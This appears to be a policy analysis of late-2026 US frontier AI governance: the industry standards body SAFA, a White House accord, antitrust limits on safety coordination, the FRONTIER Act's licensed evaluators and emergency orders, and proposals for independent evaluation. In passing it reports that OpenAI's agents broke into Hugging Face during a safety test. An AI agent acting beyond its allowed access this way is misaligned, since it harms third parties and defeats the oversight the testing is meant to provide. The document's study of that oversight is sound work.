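Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the July plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. According to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms, which wanted less risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and technology companies, which thought the government had treated new models inconsistently. Anthropic and OpenAI had both protested that the June restrictions were excessive for the safety problems involved.

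The SEC was probably chosen because FINRA was the model. The SEC has supervised private regulators since the 1930s, but its staff have no comparable experience with hacking tools or pathogens and would have had to rely on the new body or other agencies for that expertise.

The SEC's legal authority was a bigger problem. FINRA's power over brokers comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress amended in 1938 so that associations of brokers could register with the SEC, but AI developers are not brokers. The SEC can require a company that sells shares to the public to disclose serious risks, and it can punish any company that lies to investors. It could act against a developer that hid an alarming test result from its shareholders. But when a carmaker finds a fault in its brakes, the SEC can only make it tell investors, and a different agency orders the recall. Securities law gives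 the SEC no comparable power to make a developer join an AI regulator, hand over a model or postpone a launch.

An executive order could not have granted that power, so without an act of Congress the new regulator would have started as a voluntary body. SEC supervision would still have been useful, because outsiders could have complained to a public agency about the regulator's rules, and developers could have asked that agency to review decisions they thought unfair.

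### How the draft order stalled

The White House got as far as drafting an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites The Information's reporting that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. This account does not mention the SEC, so the draft may have named a different supervisor. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration. Both explanations come from anonymous sources, and both could be true, since objections from two powerful executives would carry more weight if officials were already divided.

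Trump's statements made a revival unlikely. In mid-September he rejected the industry's calls for regulation and asked why its leaders wanted rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved. If so, the companies had wanted federal involvement, and the administration made them settle the details first. They still gained from the change, because they could now write the body's charter without a government official present.

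### What SAFA would do

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. The name SAFA, the launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027, the list of tasks and the candidates to lead the body all come from anonymous sources in The Information's September 24 article.

Those sources described four main tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs, and turn developers' existing promises into specific practices. For example, a company that has promised to "secure" its most capable models might have to show who can copy the weights and how it would detect a theft. This last task could be the most useful in the short run, because each developer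 now interprets its own promises.

The standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. None of the accounts gives a review window or a default release rule. "Supporting" a test before release is a much weaker commitment than having to pass one, as Hassabis's second stage would require.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complicated evaluations and wanted to add more. A second tester might catch dangers the first missed. But if CAISI found a problem and SAFA did not, the developer could publicise the more favourable result, and the reports describe no rule for settling such disagreements.

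SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Membership was also unsettled, so Meta might have no say in writing the standards and then face pressure to follow them.

For chief executive, chair and science adviser, the working group had discussed people with very different backgrounds:

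- Sriram Krishnan advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z.
- Arati Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden.
- Condoleezza Rice is a former secretary of state.
- David Friedberg is an entrepreneur and investor.
- Beth Barnes, a candidate for science adviser, founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.
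- Paul Christiano, also considered for science adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job. Others on the list had not heard from them, and the sources did not know whether every candidate was still being considered. Few people know the field as well as Christiano, but he would have to give up his seat at the OpenAI Foundation before anyone could call him independent of the founding companies.

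The three companies have not published a budget for SAFA, a rule for sharing its cost, or a plan for who would appoint and remove board members. By early December they had not announced a launch or a chief executive either.

### The White House accord

On September 29, five days after the SAFA report, Trump published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord also covers oversight by the companies' boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

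Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that on the day of signing it was unclear what the accord covered and how it would be enforced. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

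The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model could therefore pass even if its developer had deliberately made it very good at finding software flaws. SAFA's standards could address this by giving auditors something other than the developer's intentions to measure against, and its qualifications could determine who counts as an auditor. But Meta and Nvidia, which signed the accord, are not founders of SAFA, and Meta in particular may not want auditors certified by its rivals.

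Two months after Zuckerberg and Huang spoke out against new regulation, their companies both accepted outside auditing in principle. That suggests they object mainly to a regulator, although a promise that nobody can enforce is easy to make.

### What a voluntary body can do to a member

Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". Without a statute, nearly all of them would have to come from a contract that each member signs.

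Suppose the contract requires members to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and a developer waits three weeks. SAFA could fine the developer $5 million and sue if it refused to pay. SAFA could also publish what happened, suspend the developer's vote or expel it. The developer could also resign, which would normally end its duty to follow the rules in future. A developer that resigned or was expelled could sell the same models the next day. Expulsion is FINRA's heaviest penalty because brokers need membership to do business, but expulsion from SAFA would free the worst offenders from its rules.

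The founders could discourage members from leaving by requiring a year's notice, keeping the reporting duties in force for a period after a member resigns, or collecting a large deposit that a member loses if it leaves during an investigation. A company about to earn billions from a new model might still leave. The companies would also have to agree to these terms, and those with the most to lose would be drafting them.

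Other institutions could add force that SAFA lacks:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, so a developer that advertised its compliance while breaking the rules would run a legal risk.
- Insurers, large customers and government buyers could insist on a SAFA certificate.
- In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, a court could treat SAFA's standards as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.
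- A state could write the standards into law. Illinois, for example, could accept SAFA-certified auditors for its compulsory audits.

The US nuclear industry offers some hope for such arrangements. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and compares their plants. It has no statutory power to shut a reactor, but its ratings affect what companies pay for insurance, and poor results embarrass chief executives in front of their peers. However, operators know that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close their plants if the institute fails to persuade them. AI developers have no such regulator, only the improvised use of export controls that Anthropic faced in June.

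### When safety cooperation becomes an antitrust problem

The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

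Some of SAFA's planned tasks carry more legal risk than others. If the three companies agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus, but each decides when to release its own models, a court would probably treat the agreement as ordinary standard-setting. If they agree that none of them will release a new model before March, they are restricting what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not be an adequate defense. A rule that every model must spend 60 days in testing falls between these two cases. It would be easier to defend if the tests took 60 days than if evaluators usually finished in 20.

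In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for restricting competition. The society had argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

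Standard-setting is safer, but only if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote down plastic electrical conduit, a competing product. The Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability. If SAFA's founders wrote a test that open models failed for reasons unrelated to danger, the makers of those models could bring a similar case. Harsh penalties are also risky. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange lost an antitrust case because it had made its members cut off two dealers without giving the dealers an explanation or a chance to respond. SAFA would have a greater need for fair hearings as its power to exclude companies grew.

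Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over the pace of AI development in a California federal court on September 18. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his call for slower development and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

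The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is proof of an agreement. A company can praise a rival's essay without promising to act on it, and courts usually want evidence of a commitment. SAFA's charter would be a signed commitment, so if it mentioned the pace of development, plaintiffs would have much better evidence than four public statements.

Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his essay and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which shared tests could do, while Amodei's larger aim was a coordinated change in the pace of AI development.

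A waiver had little support in Washington. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. By October the request had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. In Washington Monthly's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse". If the September reports were right, the same administration had told the companies to agree among themselves first, which left them in an awkward position.

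The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists in November, and most would also refuse an exemption. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that existing law is adequate, with some guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One contributor said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the *Professional Engineers* decision, and preferred guidance to an exemption because the agencies can withdraw guidance when it goes out of date. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

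SAFA's founders could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. A letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation can face if it registers with the government, but the organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body run by three rivals would struggle to show balance, and the protection does not extend to the companies taking part. The voluntary agreement that Thomas proposed under the Defense Production Act would protect them, because that law gives participants an antitrust defence for actions within an approved agreement. But the agreement would need a government sponsor, and the Attorney General would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would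 work.

Losing the government supervisor therefore made the antitrust problem worse. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC direct power over those commissions. SEC supervision would not have automatically given an AI regulator the same protection, since securities law does not cover AI testing, but a statute could have. SAFA has neither a statute nor a supervisor, so its safest course is to set tests and leave all timing decisions to each company. It could not then coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei want.

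### The critics and the companies' reply

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and wrote on September 13 that "the dispute is over who writes them". SAFA's reported design supports part of his complaint, since three competitors would define the frontier, choose the tests and decide who may audit. The design does not yet justify calling them a cartel, because smaller companies would be free to ignore the standards. They would be less free to do so if customers or governments began to demand SAFA's approval, and the same demand would make the standards effective.

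Other critics worry more about weak rules than about competition. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also spoke against it. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set the standards with advice from industry. Those standards could never fall below a level already reached, whereas SAFA's members could vote to lower theirs.

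Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on frontier safety and standards. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem. SAFA's supporters intend it to be more forceful than the Forum and perhaps to test models directly, so this criticism is unfair to the plan on paper, but it will be fair if the founders leave out the penalties.

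The companies' main reply is that waiting for Washington means having no common standards, though both OpenAI and Anthropic also want federal rules. This reply has gained some force because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and code, during a safety test, and Congress was making little progress before the November elections. Common rules for reporting such incidents would be useful even if they were voluntary. They would be least useful when a founder decides that a launch matters more than the company's membership in the standards authority, which is the case that most worries critics.

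## The FRONTIER Act and independent evaluators

Developers could leave SAFA at any time, but the FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest ones to hire private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It reworks the frontier provisions of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That 269-page draft also covered many other subjects, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

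### Which developers it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
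| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Register yearly; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator |

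A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, whereas Anthropic's framework would cover it on spending alone. The June text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), required a licensed evaluator for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the July bill exempts some mid-sized companies from that requirement. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended the spending test as a way to spare startups unnecessary red tape.

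Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

### What happens before a release

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the evaluators. The June draft gave most of that work to CAISI, which has no role in the July bill.

By the time it releases a model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. The bill does not require anyone outside the company to see the model before release. It sets no review window, so it has no default release rule.

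The evaluator mainly assesses the developer's whole system for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models the developer uses only internally. Reports are due at least every six months, so a developer could finish and release a model between reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model, but the order would not delay the release.

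### How an evaluator would get, do and lose the job

The bill calls the evaluators "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. They are separate from the compliance auditors that large developers hire each year, who need no licence. The process would run as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary issues licensing rules. These must cover conflicts of interest and make evaluators disclose their sources of funding.
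2. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. The developer chooses among the licensed evaluators. It has one year from the date on which the Under Secretary first licenses an evaluator with room for a client, or 90 days from entering the top tier if that is later.
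4. The evaluator gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will fix, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.
6. If an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the evaluator must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
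7. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an evaluator that submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence, failed in its duties or let its methods become obsolete. Revocation is also compulsory if a model that the evaluator verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards.

The July bill adds an exception to the last rule. An evaluator keeps its licence if it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Under the June draft, an evaluator could have lost its licence over a failure it had warned about. The exception gives evaluators a good reason to report problems in writing.

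The FRONTIER Act has no rule on who pays the evaluator, though the developer presumably would, since it hires the evaluator. The Act bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the result, and Anthropic's draft bill has a similar payment rule. The Act doesn't apply its own rule to licensed evaluators, who have the more important job, but the Under Secretary could do so through the conflict-of-interest rules. The Act also doesn't require rotation or random assignment of evaluators, or stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator with another licensed one.

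Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the evaluator, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But this protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

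### A test that weighs benefits against catastrophe

Evaluators would judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate to make its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. That standard could be very lenient. For example, an evaluator might estimate that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which averages ten deaths a year. If the evaluator values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million, and a model that brings its users billions of dollars in benefits passes easily. An evaluator could give more weight to very large disasters, but the bill does not require it.

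A developer that fails this test must describe how it will respond. The evaluator's opinion of this response goes to the Under Secretary, but the developer does not have to publish that opinion. The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this could refer to corrective action by the evaluator. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply to breaches such as refusing access or misleading the Under Secretary.

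### No budget and no board

The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let the agency charge fees to evaluators and large developers to recover its costs. The July bill authorises no money, and its only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. The new office would have to vet evaluators, read their reports and settle disputes over redactions with whatever money Congress or the department gave it.

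It would have no board. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The bill doesn't require a board for the evaluators either, although they would have to audit whether their own leaders are independent of the industry.

The duty to hire an evaluator begins only after the Under Secretary issues the first licence, so an administration that disliked the law could weaken it by licensing slowly, or keep the duty from ever beginning by issuing no licences. Even willing officials would need time. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the first licence followed a year later, developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire an evaluator, and the first reports might not arrive until July 2029.

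### Emergency orders

The June draft had no emergency power to block a model. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not need a court's permission, which Anthropic's draft would require.

A provisional order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

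The bill uses an unusual definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close even if the harm is not. Commerce would probably lose the case of the virus-planning model under Anthropic's draft, but under this bill it could argue that the risk is present as soon as people can use the model. The same argument could apply to many very capable models, which makes the procedural protections important.

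A large gap in those protections is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice that long without a judge reviewing it. The developer would at least get a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

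The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could still use export controls by citing a lesser danger, such as foreign access to hacking tools. The government might then face fewer constraints when acting against a moderate risk than against a grave one.

### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. The word "new" may lead to litigation, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. States would keep their general consumer protection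 laws, child-safety rules and control over their own purchasing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for violations.

The June draft would have preempted any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models for a period of three years, and its federal safety duties would have expired at the same time. The July version preempts fewer state laws but has no end date. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Narrowing the preemption resolves much of that objection, although states would now need an act of Congress to regain their powers.

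The bill's preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire an auditor. Khan feared the same sequence in OpenAI's blueprint. If courts read the clause as the sponsors do, California could not enforce its own framework requirement during that year. The July bill also drops the June draft's whistleblower protection, though state whistleblower laws appear to fall outside the three preempted areas.

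### From regulatory markets to a federal bill

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. The government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that lawmakers need to build institutions that can generate rules, in addition to writing rules themselves. Her examples include a register of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would set up a register of large frontier developers alongside its market for evaluators.

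California's SB 813, a bill from state senator Jerry McNerney, would have given companies protection from some lawsuits in return for voluntary certification by an independent organisation. It did not pass in the 2025 session, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), and its supporters at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, planned a revised version for 2026. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, hoped other states would copy the approach and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal", as quoted in the Office of State Sen. Jerry McNerney's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature has since authorised a pilot programme.

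The FRONTIER Act replaces the reward with compulsion. The largest developers must take part and get no protection from lawsuits, while their evaluators do.

### The case for a market in evaluators

Supporters expect the bill to establish independent AI evaluation as a profession, which it barely is today. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield writes that tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and "a rounding error" into overseeing it. She thinks licensed evaluators would draw money and talent into the science of measuring AI. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes the profession will attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from safety institutes. Each evaluator would build a track record that others could check.

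Flexibility is the other main argument. Freedman thinks AI changes too fast for Congress to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged, and Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without putting a testing method into law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called private evaluators "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" when it presented the June draft.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in an August Fortune article that other high-stakes industries have independent institutions so that public safety does not depend on companies' voluntary disclosures. This is a good argument for compulsory outside examination, but a less persuasive one for letting developers choose the examiner, since an airline or nuclear operator cannot replace its federal regulator with a more agreeable one.

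### Lenient evaluators, scarce staff and federal power

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls the developer's choice of evaluator a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they underestimate it. Licensing would at least keep out the worst evaluators, unlike Anthropic's system of self-certification. But developers could still choose the most lenient of the licensed evaluators, and experiments with paid auditors suggest this is a real danger.

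Revocation may come too late to deter lax evaluation. An evaluator that approved a developer with a 2% annual chance of catastrophe could expect to collect fees for about 50 years before a catastrophe exposed the mistake. The Under Secretary could discover the mistake much sooner by ordering a second assessment, but only with enough expert staff. Insurance has a similar weakness, because insurers have little data on such rare events and a catastrophe could exceed their capital.

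Qualified staff will be scarce whatever the pay. The former AI company engineers whom the Foundation for American Innovation hopes to recruit may still own shares in their old employers. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool of candidates further, but loose rules would make a licence less credible. Evaluators could subcontract specialised work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market had enough capacity. But licensing a single evaluator would start the one-year clock for every top-tier developer, even if that evaluator could take only one client.

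Critics have complained since the June draft that the government would have too little power. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The emergency power addresses part of this criticism, but Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, still called the July bill "not perfect" and only a first step. The remaining weakness is the wide gap between an evaluator's recommendation, which a developer may be free to reject, and an emergency order. Giving the Under Secretary power to compel specific fixes would narrow that gap, but it would also bring the scheme closer to the kind of regulation Trump opposes. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition as a reason consensus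 was hard to reach.

### Status after the November elections

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the window to act before the elections was by then "essentially shut".

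LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were meanwhile negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, a month after the elections. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

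## Designs from outside the companies

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its own evaluator, and an official the president can dismiss would control the evaluators' licences. Three designs by people who do not work for developers try to avoid one or both weaknesses. The first, by a group writing for a foreign-policy think tank, would divide oversight among several institutions. The second, by a Harvard law professor, would create a federal commission. The third, by a Berkeley law professor, would combine an independent written standard with outside auditors.

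### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their design for the Council on Foreign Relations on July 23, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They think a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be a reasonable choice, and that the legal form was never the hard part. They are more concerned with five questions that Hassabis's essay and the White House's July plan left open:

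- How can a body judge companies that pay for it? A majority of public members may not be enough.
- How should it handle findings that affect national security? If it works too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could become an offshoot of them without their protections. If it avoids the subject, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.
- Who would accept its verdicts? Allied governments would hesitate to treat an American body funded by industry as an arbiter of international standards, and the public would distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
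- How would it get access to models, and to people who can test them?
- What can its measurements support, when benchmarks go out of date and no agreed practice turns results into changes in how developers release models?

Their main answer to the first question is to separate three jobs: specification, infrastructure and evaluation. In a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, the specification defines what counts as breaking in and how much success makes a model dangerous. The infrastructure is the simulated network that every evaluator uses. The evaluation is running the test on a particular model and reporting the result.

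Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the specifications. Companies would instead pay for the infrastructure through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit.

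The separated design would fix a serious fault in the companies' plans. SAFA's three founders would write the standards, choose the benchmarks and perhaps run the tests. Hassabis would give all three jobs to one body funded mostly by industry. If the jobs were separated, a company that disliked a threshold could not cut the budget of the people who set it.

Industry could still influence results through the infrastructure, because whoever builds the simulated network decides how hard it is to break into. If the network is unrealistically secure, dangerous models will look harmless. The specification writers would therefore also need to approve the infrastructure.

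The source of the neutral money is also unclear. A strict reading of the rule excludes a compulsory levy on developers, and even grants from a charity whose wealth comes from AI shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation. The design does not specify who would pay the evaluators either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now depend on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select.

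Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that no institution has done frontier evaluation at scale, and they expect talent to be the scarcest resource. They propose scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators do not treat the job as a route to working for a developer. Freedman and Hadfield think that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of the expertise, and that the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. The disagreement is partly about scale, since a few small organisations may know how to test a model well but lack the people to test every important release.

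### Access that a company cannot quietly withdraw

Hassabis left open the question of access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that each company commit to several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A company could not then shut out testers after a bad result and still present itself as a sponsor of independent testing. The agreement would also cover internal systems that the company has not deployed.

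However, a company could refuse to sign a contract, or break it and pay damages, because American courts rarely force an unwilling party to keep cooperating when money would be an adequate remedy. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators of the largest developers a firmer right, backed by daily fines.

Either approach would have to define access, which can mean the public version of a model, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or its weights. A tester with only the public version can report that the model refused to help design a virus, but may not be able to tell whether it is capable of doing so. If an agreement promised access without specifying the kind, the company could offer the least revealing one.

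### Ratings, confidential findings and classified details

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose setting up three tiers of disclosure before an evaluator makes its first dangerous finding. The tiers would give the public some reason to trust the evaluator without publishing details that help attackers. If an evaluator found that a model could take over a water utility's control software, for example, the public would see an unclassified rating. The developer would also get confidential findings, such as the wording that got past its safeguards. Classified details, such as how the attack worked, would go only to people with security clearances.

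They want these tiers from the first day because national-security designations expand when nobody has defined them. The White House has since, for example, cited national security to withhold a testing framework that an official had called unclassified. A small group with clearances inside the intelligence community would also share what it knows about real threats with evaluators, who could then improve their tests without the government writing them.

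A private body would need a formal link to the government for the classified tier to work. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A finding that SAFA made on its own would usually fall outside that definition, so only contracts and trade-secret law would protect it. The government could solve this by commissioning the most sensitive tests.

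The tiers also complicate the recommendation to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. The US government shares secrets selectively, so a representative from Seoul or Brussels, or a civil-liberties advocate without a clearance, might have to judge a rating without seeing the evidence for it. These members could still insist on tests of privacy and other rights, which would have protected funding under the design.

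Because the science of measurement is immature, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would label early evaluations provisional. This is more honest than issuing a one-off certificate, but it gives less evidence of whether a particular new model is safe to release. Their design has no review window, default release rule or power to block a release, so a developer could launch a model with a poor rating.

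Under this proposal, a small coalition would draft the full plan with the companies and the government. The coalition would include a research institution trusted on defence, a civil-society group, benchmark engineers, measurement scientists and a neutral convener. The White House reportedly did the reverse, leaving the companies to agree on standards first.

### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

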